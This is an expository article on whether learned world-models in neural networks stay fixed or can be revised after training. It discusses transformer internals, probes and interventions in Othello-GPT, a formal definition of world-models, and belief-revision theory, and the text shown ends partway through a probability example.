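# Fixed and revisable world-models in learned AI systems

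## How a network is trained and what can change afterwards

In artificial intelligence, a world-model is a system's internal representation of the environment that produced its data. For instance, a neural network that has received only lists of moves from a board game may represent the board, although nobody showed it one. The network develops this representation through training, but the environment can keep changing after training ends. The pieces move, and occasionally the rules change too. Whether the representation can be updated to match these changes depends on which parts of the network stay fixed after training, which change with each new input, and what information each part holds.

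### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called *weights*. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called *activations*. A new input changes the activations but not the weights, just as typing new figures into a spreadsheet changes the calculated values but not the formulas.

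Training sets the weights. Most language models start with *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or any other unit from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every item in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came. For a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and weights $\theta$, the error is

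$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

which is small when the network gave the actual tokens a high probability. The procedure works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower $L$, moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch of sequences. Nothing in this loop refers to an environment.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small networks this way on the board game Othello. The vocabulary has 66 tokens, one for each of the 64 squares, one for a skipped turn and one for padding. Each single-game network trained on 20 million games, going through the full set 250 times. The games are randomly sampled sequences of legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other move none. On a scale where 0 is a uniform guess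 over all moves and 1 is perfect prediction, the network trained on ordinary Othello scored 0.995. Which moves are legal depends on the positions of the black and white discs, which the input never lists. Such a score is hard to reach without keeping track of the discs somehow, but the score alone does not prove that the network uses anything like a board to do so.

### Inside a transformer

The Othello networks are *transformers*, the architecture also used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence and passes it through a series of layers. In the Othello networks, each list has 512 numbers and there are eight layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the numbers at the twentieth move can depend on what the network has computed at the first nineteen. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP)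 transforms the numbers at each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the list; each adds its result to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, and without the rescaling steps that they also leave out, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

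where $h_0$ is the list that the network makes from the input tokens themselves. Written out, $h_\ell$ is $h_0$ plus everything that the attention parts and MLPs have added up to that layer. This running sum is the *residual stream*, an idea that the Bau Lab, a university research group, credits in its course notes to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The prediction comes from the sum after the last layer, $h_L$. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the network rescales it once more (LN) and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary:

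$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Every $h$ in these formulas consists of activations, which differ from input to input, while the matrix $W_U$ and the constants inside $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}$ are weights, which are the same for every input.

The residual stream is also where researchers tend to look for a world-model. They use two tools. A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict some property of the environment from a network's activations. If it predicts the property correctly on new inputs, the activations encode that property. An *intervention* is an edit to the activations while the network is running. If the output then changes as it would if the property itself had changed, the network also uses that information.

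*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a small example. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Reading that one number is about the simplest possible probe. The researchers also intervened on the neuron, and the network wrote negative text when they held its activation at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

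### Changing behaviour through the context or the weights

In ordinary use, a network's weights stay fixed after training. Its behaviour can still change, because its activations depend on the *context*. The context is the text or data in its current input, such as a prompt, a document or the moves of a game so far. In a standard example given in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, and the model supplies the French. This is *in-context learning*, which researchers first demonstrated systematically in GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

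According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Tom Brown and colleagues originally used "in-context learning" to mean that a model draws on knowledge from its training to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. *Nested Learning* itself uses the term more widely, for any adaptation of a model to its context. The wider sense is useful because it leaves open how much the model has learned from the context. For example, a model that learned French during training may need the word pairs in its context only to identify the task.

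*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network, and it changes the weights. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) describes an early case in which GPT-2, a general language model, was trained further on 20,000 championship Othello games. Afterwards it produced Othello play whatever the prompt. It got further into a game than GPT-3, which had only a few examples in its context to work from, but it still fell short of a full 60-move game. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning works better than giving examples in context.

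Changing a model's weights and adding text to its prompt can have effects that are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), models with edited weights and no examples in the prompt did about as well as unedited models with eight examples. In another test, an unedited model solved 40.8% of a set of problems from the bare prompt and 59.0% when the prompt included a trigger phrase. After a weight update, it solved 59.1% without the phrase, and adding the phrase made no difference.

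Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed mathematically that running a transformer with a context is equivalent to running it without that context after a small, "low-rank" change to the weights of its MLPs. This change exists only in the equation and depends on the context; the stored weights stay the same. The function from question to answer can therefore change even when the weights are fixed. Examples in the context and fine-tuning differ in how long their effects last. Removing the examples returns the model to its earlier behavior, whereas a fine-tuned model applies its new weights to every later input.

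### A game under a changed rule

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs then change colour. Chawla and colleagues built a variant, *NoMidFlip*, with the same opening position and the same test for legal moves, but in which only the discs at the two ends of the trapped line change colour. For example, if White traps a row of four black discs, all four turn white in Othello, but the middle two stay black in NoMidFlip. Rows of one or two discs change in the same way in both games, so a sequence of moves can be legal in both for some time before it is legal in only one.

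If a network trained only on ordinary Othello is given games played under NoMidFlip, the list of moves will eventually include one that would be illegal if all the trapped discs had changed colour. What in the network could change in response?

The smallest change the network could make would be to its estimate of the board, which it recomputes after every move. It could change a disc in that estimate from white back to black and keep applying Othello's rule. Its predictions would improve for a few moves, then go wrong again at the next long row.

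It could also change the rule it applies, and treat only the outer discs of each row as changing colour for the rest of the game. How hard this is depends on which games it was trained on. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on 40 million games, half from each version, and the same weights scored 0.991 on Othello and 0.983 on NoMidFlip. A network like that has already learned both rules and only has to select one, whereas the network in the example has learned only Othello's rule and would have to infer the other from the moves in its context.

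In both games, the board can be described with the same variables, which record whether each square is empty, holds the current player's disc or holds the opponent's. Other rule changes would require new variables. If a disc that had changed colour twice could never change again, two boards could look identical and still lead to different games, because their discs have different histories. Neither correcting the colours nor adding a rule that refers only to them would help. The network would need another variable, such as the number of times each disc has changed colour.

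The weights belong in a separate column from the board, the rule and the variables because they are a place where a change can be stored, not a kind of content. If the weights stay fixed, any adjustment exists only in the activations and is lost when the next game starts with an empty context. Fine-tuning on NoMidFlip games would make the adjustment last, but a change in the weights does not show whether the network has learned the new rule or a set of exceptions to the old one that covers the games in the new data. Good predictions on ordinary positions would not show this either. Chawla and colleagues caution that a network's behaviour where two sets of rules agree reveals little about the mechanism it uses where they conflict.

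Their experiments do not show what the network trained only on Othello would do. They mixed the games in equal parts from the start of training, so their results concern rules that were already in a network's training data. They also used only one small architecture.

### Two uses of "world model"

Researchers use the phrase "world model" in two ways, and work on one is easily mistaken for work on the other. Both uses come from an idea in psychology. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting.

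Engineers took this suggestion literally and built a separate module to predict the effects of actions. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) describes such a design. One network chooses actions, and a second, the "model network", predicts the inputs that will follow, including signals for pain and pleasure. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) used the phrase "world model" for a learned module that their system used to plan its actions.

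In one version of Schmidhuber's algorithm, the model network first learns from random interactions, and its weights then stay frozen while the controller learns. He wrote that this version is "bound to fail as soon as the environment changes significantly". In the other version, both networks keep learning, which suits a changing environment. However, when the controller encounters new situations, the model network may overwrite weights that worked well in earlier ones.

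The best-known version of this design is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a simulated racing car. A vision module compresses each video frame into 32 numbers. A memory module predicts the next 32 from these numbers and the car's current action, and a very small controller steers. The vision and memory modules have about 4.8 million adjustable numbers in total and learned from 10,000 random drives, without any information about rewards. The controller has 867 adjustable numbers. The full system scored 906 on average, above the 900 needed to solve the task. The same kind of controller scored 632 and wobbled on the corners when it had access only to the vision module. In a second experiment, the controller trained entirely inside a learned model of a video game and then transferred to the actual game.

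In systems like these, the designers decide where the world model is and what it should predict. The term is also used for a representation that appears inside a network trained for another task, such as a representation of the board in a network trained to predict moves. Li and colleagues, who distinguish the two uses, require only that such a representation capture the current state of the world, not that it simulate the effects of actions. They add that a module like Ha and Schmidhuber's does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense, because a network can be built to predict the next frame without holding the state of the environment in a form that a simple function could read.

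From here on, the main subject is the representation inside the network, and "world-model", with a hyphen, refers to that. Nobody put it there on purpose, so researchers have to establish that it exists before they can ask whether it changes.

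## What counts as a world-model inside a network

The claim that a network "contains" a model of its environment means little on its own, because a complicated enough function could extract almost anything from a few hundred activations. Li and colleagues wrote their definition to make such claims testable. It consists of one equation and several conditions that rule out trivial ways of satisfying it.

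### The definition

The definition starts with a world $W$, which is whatever produced the data. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the world into an input in the space $X$, and the network $f$ turns that input into an output in the space $Y$. In Othello, $W$ is the game with its board and discs, $\alpha$ keeps only the list of moves, and $f$ returns a probability for each possible next move. A network works in layers, so one can cut it after any layer and treat it as two functions, $f_1$ before the cut and $f_2$ after it:

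$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y, \qquad f = f_2\circ f_1.$$

The symbol $\circ$ means "after", so $f_2\circ f_1$ applies $f_1$ and then $f_2$. $Z$ is the space of activations at the cut. In a transformer, this is the residual stream after the chosen layer.

The world-model $M$ is a simplified description of $W$, such as the contents of the 64 squares. There are two ways to obtain it. A function $\varphi_1$ goes directly from the world to the description, like a person looking at the board and writing down where the discs are. A function $g$ goes from the activations to the description, and this is the probe. The network contains the world-model if both give the same answer:

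$$\varphi_1 = g\circ f_1\circ \alpha.$$

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the observation function is a camera, and the world-model is a floor plan with the robot's position on it. If a simple function of the robot's activations gives its correct position on the plan, the equation holds.

Without further restrictions, the equation would always hold. One could choose any $g$, call its output $M$, and define $\varphi_1$ as whatever makes the two sides equal. Both functions must therefore come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. $g$ is usually a linear function or the value of a single neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$, because nobody has an exact mathematical description of, say, a living room. Li and colleagues accept functions that a person can describe in reasonable terms, and admit that this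 class is vague. They also expect the equation to hold only approximately in real networks.

The equation describes the state at one moment and has no term for the rules, but the rules must still affect both halves of the network. In Othello, $f_1$ has to turn a list of moves into a board, so it must reproduce the effect of the rule for flipping discs. $f_2$ can then determine which moves are legal. A new move changes the activations in $Z$ while $f_1$ and $f_2$ stay the same. A new rule would require $f_1$ or $f_2$ to behave differently, either because its weights have changed or because it already treats different inputs differently, as in the network that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games.

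### Learned, emergent and causal

A probe can succeed because the information was already easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world-model *learned* only if no comparably simple function $h: X\to M$ of the input satisfies $h = g\circ f_1$. Simplicity is hard to compare when $X$ and $Z$ have very different sizes, because a linear function of more variables has more parameters. In that case they suggest a control from Hewitt and Liang, which replaces $f_1$ with a random function and checks whether a probe can still read $M$.

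The information may also be part of the task. For example, we would expect a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative to contain the label. A world-model is *emergent* if no simple function $h: Y\to M$ recovers it from the output, that is, if no simple $h$ satisfies $h\circ f_2 = g$. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

Finally, the network may not use the information. Suppose the activations have two parts, and the board is in one part while $f_2$ reads only the other. The probe would work perfectly and the board would have no effect on the output. For a *causal* world-model, $M$ must determine at least some aspect $A$ of the output. With $h$ now standing for the function that extracts this aspect from $Y$, there must be a function $\varphi_2: M\to A$ such that

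$$h\circ f_2 = \varphi_2\circ g.$$

If $A$ is the whole output, the model is causally complete, and anyone who knew $M$ could predict everything the network does. Li and colleagues think this is possible for small synthetic tasks but unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect to find only *local* world-models, which satisfy the conditions for some subset of worlds $W'\subset W$ and may explain nothing elsewhere. So when a probe stops working in a new setting, as some do when the conversation changes, the setting may fall outside $W'$, and the network may not have revised any belief.

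### Some hard cases

A program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking it up in a table of all possible move sequences. There are at most $9! = 362{,}880$ orders in which to fill the nine squares, so the table would be easy to build. Li and colleagues find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, which is one reason their definition does not rely on accuracy. The program fails the emergent condition because its output is itself a board.

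A table that returns only the legal moves is harder to exclude. Suppose its inner state is a long list of zeros with a single 1 at the row for the moves so far. A linear probe could then read the board by storing one board for each row. The equation would hold, but the boards would be stored in the probe rather than the table. Fitting the probe on some sequences and testing it on others would reveal this, because the boards stored for one set of rows are useless for the rest.

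If a network's input were counts of which words occur near each other in text, that input would already contain a rough map of the world. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that systems such as word2vec assign to words, have directions that correspond to relationships, for instance between a country and its capital. Li and colleagues point out that simple linear projections of the counts come very close to these embeddings, so the system may not have discovered the relationships itself.

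In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of language models. Li and colleagues say that more work is needed before anyone can call this a learned world-model. The prompt is a place name, which doesn't contain the counts, but the training text does, and the network may have done little more than store them. Whether that qualifies as learning depends on whether one compares the activations with the prompt or with all the training text.

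Suppose a network receives one reading at a time from a physical system with $n$ variables and has to predict the next. By a theorem of Takens, any $2n+1$ consecutive readings generally contain a smooth copy of the full system, so finding such a copy in the network's activations is less impressive than it looks.

The sentiment neuron from the previous section does better, though it does not meet every condition. The world includes the reviewers and their moods, the input is the text, and the output is the next character. $M$ is the reviewer's mood, $\varphi_1$ is a human label, and $g$ reads one neuron. No single input character reveals the mood, so the model is learned if the comparison allows only functions as simple as reading one character. If the comparison also allows counting words such as "great" and "awful", this is less clear. The model is causal because the intervention showed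 that the neuron affects the sentiment of the text. It is incomplete because the mood of a review does not determine its next character.

### Othello-GPT

Most of the evidence for world-models in this sense comes from one small network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict moves in the board game Othello. Their team included all three researchers who later proposed the definition. Othello-GPT has the same number of layers as the networks of Chawla and colleagues, but a vocabulary of only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, because the four centre squares are full from the start. The team trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The most probable move was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the first version and 5.17%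 for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorisation could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never began with one of them, C5. That network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. A nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7% at the seventh layer. A probe this flexible might have learned to compute the board state itself, so they also tried it on a network with random weights, where its error was 26.2%, barely better than a linear probe's. Training must therefore have added information about the board that the nonlinear probe could use.

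To test whether the network also used this representation, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified it as black. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's $N$ most probable moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more interesting for the question of revision because it indicates that the network's test of legality works on boards that could not have occurred in its training data.

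The edits were also hard to maintain. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original colour, and they had to repeat the edit at later layers until it held. Attention kept bringing in information from the unedited activations for earlier moves. A change to the estimated board thus tends to disappear when the network has other evidence for the old board.

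### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because of the labels the researchers had chosen. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes to the same network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. The best of these probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe that used "black" and "white" instead.

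A little algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let $m=+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t=+1$ when it is Black's turn and $-1$ when it is White's. The colour of the disc is then

$$c = m\,t,$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. A linear function can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour from the two of them, even if the network encodes both perfectly. A nonlinear probe can. For predicting legal moves, $m$ is the more useful variable anyway, because Othello's rules are the same for both players.

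Nanda and colleagues also made interventions simpler by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same coding, and linear probes that work even in a single-layer version of the network.

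The choice of variables also affects what counts as a change. When a player places a disc, most of the other discs keep their colour, but each of these switches between "mine" and "yours" because the turn passes to the opponent. Someone who probed for the wrong variables could mistake the change of turn for a change to most of the board. Nanda and colleagues give a similar example of a network that computes gravitational forces. If it had a neuron for the square of a distance, one could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

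By the end of 2023, Othello-GPT had met the conditions fairly well. A simple function could read the board from the network's activations, but did not seem able to read it from the list of moves alone. The network produced only moves as output, and editing its internal representation of the board changed that output as expected. But this evidence came from one architecture and one game, and later work has tested how well the findings hold up.

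### Replications and rechecks

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text gave no clear advantage and often made results slightly worse.

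Yuan and Søgaard compared two models' final activations on the same games instead of probing for a board. They found a linear map from one set of activations to the other and measured how similar the two sets were after the mapping. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world-model than the earlier probes, but that seems too generous, because two models can have similar activations when both encode the same list of moves, whether or not either represents the board. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and such models still made an illegal move about 27% to 38% of the time on random games. The good predictions across model families are solid evidence that many transformers can learn the task, but the similarity scores are much weaker evidence of how they do it.

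Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, went back to the probes and asked how well one could predict the board without them. He calls this score the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best possible score from the full input, and the gap between the two is the *headroom*. If $R$ is the probe's score, $F$ the floor and $C$ the ceiling, the share of the headroom that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{R-F}{C-F}.$$

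This amounts to a graded version of the condition that a world-model be learned.

For Othello, Garg's strictest floor uses whether a square has been played on, by which player, and how long ago, but it ignores captures, so discs never change colour. This gives about 80% accuracy. A linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether the network keeps track of captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom. The ceiling here is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board completely.

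Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white was 89% accurate, less than the original probe, and recovered 45% of the headroom. He fitted it on fewer positions, so this doesn't contradict the earlier figure. His floor is also limited because it ignores captures. A floor that guessed at them with crude shortcuts would score higher, which would reduce the probe's advantage.

Garg applied the same procedure to published probes of language models, with floors based only on the wording or spelling of the input. The table gives some of his results. Scores for places are $R^2$, the share of variation in the coordinates that the prediction explains, and the other scores are accuracies.

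| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in New York City, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, with a probe fitted on number comparisons, Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age, Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| Othello board, black/white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
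| Othello board, mine/theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The probe for age scores very well, but the words in the conversation predict age almost as well. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's characteristics, so the score can't show whether the network represents them. For places around the world, the network clearly adds information beyond the spelling of their names. But Garg did not use word co-occurrence as a baseline, so his result doesn't show how much of the map was already in the training text.

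Floors and ceilings matter even more when the environment changes. In another experiment, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The studies disagree by some hidden amount, which the network has to infer. When he tested the networks on noisier studies, the probe's $R^2$ for the hidden disagreement fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, because noisier studies provide less information about it. With a floor of zero, the probe recovered 84% of the headroom before the change and 85% after it. A lower probe score in a new environment is therefore not enough to show that a network's representation has got worse.

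None of these corrections tests whether a network uses the information the probe reads. Garg presents them as a step to take before interventions, which already exist for Othello.

### Rules as well as states

A board position is a state, and a network could represent it well without representing the rules in any form a probe could find. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for signs of the rules in the original Othello-GPT. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps no opposing discs, and making a move that only the other player could legally make. Of 1,000 games the network generated from its own predictions, 885 were legal throughout.

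They then took randomly generated legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one, so that the network received the same earlier moves followed by either a legal or an illegal move. A linear probe at layer 5 distinguished the two with 89% accuracy. A probe that also classified the kind of violation was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on occupied squares, the violation that a person would probably spot first.

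Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one step to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert,$$

where $z_t$ stands for the activations at move $t$, and looks for a point after which the steps become shorter than usual. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it ranks the illegal one higher about 68% of the time. This rises to about 75% if a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active features, processes the activations first. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap a good deal.

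These results show that the network's activations distinguish moves that break the rules from moves that don't, but they don't identify the rules themselves. Similarly, a calculator's display shows the sum of two numbers without showing how its circuits added them. The network might compute legality by applying its rules to a board, while the rules would lie in how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. Part of what the probe detects may also simply be that the input is unusual, since Othello-GPT never received an illegal move in training. The probe can tell the kinds of violation apart, which suggests that it detects more than unusual input, but Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether pushing the activations towards a violation changes what the network predicts.

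### One model or many local rules

Even if Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, the network may not work out captures with one procedure that applies everywhere, as a programmer would. Researchers who analyzed it in 2024 found many separate decision rules, each confined to a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the network had nothing more general, although they could not exclude it. On this view, Othello-GPT has learned many local shortcuts that together produce a representation of the board.

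Other evidence points in the same direction. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer at which the network's top predictions first matched the legal moves. If the network always worked out the board and then chose from it, the board should come first. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and more often towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, the remaining empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so a shortcut that checks only an empty square and its neighbours might be enough. Cao and colleagues also cite work by Vafa and colleagues on the version trained on championship games. That version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board, and it produced mostly invalid games once the researchers replaced even a small fraction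 of its moves with other legal ones.

One reply is that the network's internal board still affects its predictions when shortcuts are available. Nanda and colleagues repeated their interventions on positions after move 30, and the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use quick local checks in its early layers and correct them with the board later, or it may use both in parallel. The failures Vafa and colleagues found did not appear in the version trained on random games, which suggests that they have more to do with the training data than with what a transformer can learn.

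Another reply is based on the architecture. A transformer with eight layers has only eight steps for the whole game, however long it is, so it can't replay the moves one after another as a person can when updating a board sixty times in a row. It has to work out many squares in parallel, and local rules are a sensible way to do that. Cao and colleagues describe a study in which Singh and colleagues found that neurons for the trapping condition were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, so these rules have at least some order.

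In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This counts against the claim that networks learn only simple shortcuts. But Leela receives the board as input and learns to choose strong moves, so this result can't show how Othello-GPT works out a board from a list of moves.

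The definition requires only that a simple function can read the board and that the board affects the output. A thousand local rules that together produce the right board would satisfy it as well as a single general procedure would. Li and colleagues say that a network can combine a world-model with miscellaneous shortcuts, in which case the world-model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

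The difference matters a great deal for revision, though. In NoMidFlip, the middle discs of a long trapped row keep their colour. A player could trap a row long enough for this to matter in 180 combinations of playable square and direction. If the network had one general procedure for capturing discs, a single change would correct all 180, whereas if it had a separate rule for each, further training would change only the rules that came up in the new games.

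Changing the state would be easy in either case, because local rules can still store their results in the same form, and an edit to one square works however the network computed that square. Difficulty would arise only when changing the rules of the game. One way to check would be to train a network on the new rule in one part of the board and test it in another, much as the inductive bias probe tests whether what a network learns on some inputs carries over to others with the same state. A network made of separate local rules might play NoMidFlip along the top edge and ordinary Othello everywhere else, so we could not simply say that it had or had not revised its model of the game.

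## Updating a state, choosing a rule and revising a model

A good model often needs no revision when new data arrive. A model of a board game, for example, can update its internal board after a move and keep everything else the same. A model that covers several games can also switch between them without being revised. A change counts as a revision only if it goes beyond what the model already provides for, so we need to specify exactly what a model contains to tell whether it has been revised.

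### Four kinds of change

Imagine a machine with two modes, A and B. At every step it shows a light, usually green in mode A and red in mode B, and an observer sees only the lights. To predict them, a learner needs a set $S$ of possible states, in this case the two modes, and a set $R$ of rules. Each rule specifies how often the machine changes mode and how reliable its light is. After the lights $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the learner gives each pair of a rule $r$ and a state $s$ the probability

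$$p(r,s\mid x_{1:t}) = p(r\mid x_{1:t})\;p(s\mid r,x_{1:t}).$$

Four things can change here: the two factors on the right, and the two sets that $r$ and $s$ come from.

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State update | $p(s\mid r,x_{1:t})$ | The light turns red, so mode B becomes more likely |
| Rule selection | $p(r\mid x_{1:t})$ | The learner has one rule for steady machines and one for restless machines, and the lights fit the restless one |
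| Learning a new rule | $R$ | The machine changes mode at 40% of steps, which no rule in $R$ covers |
| Changing the variables | $S$ | The machine changes mode after every fifth light, so the learner has to count lights |

Only a change in $R$ or $S$ is a revision.

The kind of change depends on the rules and states the learner starts with. If $R$ already contained a rule for every possible frequency, the learner could settle on 40% by rule selection alone. If $S$ had ten states, one for each combination of a mode and a count from one to five, the learner could predict the fifth-light machine without a new variable. Classifying a change in a network's behaviour therefore requires establishing which rules and variables the network had before the change.

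### Belief revision in logic

The standard theory of belief change in philosophy and computer science dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set $K$ of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. This is an idealisation, since nobody draws all the consequences of what they believe.

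Suppose the agent learns a new sentence $p$. Adding $p$ and its consequences without removing anything gives the set $K+p$, which may contradict itself. Revision gives a set $K*p$ that has to meet several postulates:

- *Success*: $p$ is in $K*p$, so the agent accepts the new information.
- *Consistency*: $K*p$ contains no contradiction, unless $p$ is itself contradictory.
- *Minimal change*: $K*p$ contains nothing that is not in $K+p$, and if $K$ does not contradict $p$, then $K*p = K+p$. The agent gives up old beliefs only when forced to, and as few as possible.

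Suppose the learner believes that the machine is in mode A and that the light is always green in mode A. Then the light turns red. The success postulate requires the learner to accept that the light is red, and the consistency postulate requires it to give up one of the other two beliefs. The postulates do not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and giving up the least useful first. Laws of nature explain more than single facts do, so the learner would update its state to mode B rather than revise its rule about the light. That is sensible as long as the rules stay the same. If the rule had changed, the learner would make the same mistake as an Othello network that keeps correcting single discs.

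Not everyone accepts the success postulate, because an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to believe. In Makinson's "screened revision", some core beliefs are immune to revision, and the agent rejects any input that contradicts them.

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the proposal, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob does not. Two networks could likewise predict the same moves on every board but respond differently to the same further training, if one had a general rule for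 captures and the other had many local ones.

Many logicians also distinguish revising from updating. Suppose an agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book on it, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells her that a person has *since* put a book on the table, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may still be there. Logicians call the first case revision, because she has learned more about the same situation, and the second updating, because the situation has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed one way to keep them apart in 1992, which is to attach a time to every sentence. Of the four kinds of change, both cases are state updates, since neither involves a new rule or variable.

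AGM applies only partly to neural networks, because a network does not store a list of sentences and its predictions come in degrees. The language of basic AGM is also fixed, so the theory gives little guidance on changing the variables. The postulates are still useful as questions about behaviour. For example, after researchers edit a fact in a network's weights, they can check whether the network's behaviour reflects the new fact, whether its outputs contradict each other, and whether its outputs about unrelated facts stay the same.

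### A state update in numbers

Probability theory replaces sentences with degrees of belief. Suppose the machine keeps its mode from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and its light is correct with probability 0.8. Let $b$ be the probability that it is in mode A. Before each new light, the learner allows for a possible change of mode,

$$\bar b = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b),$$

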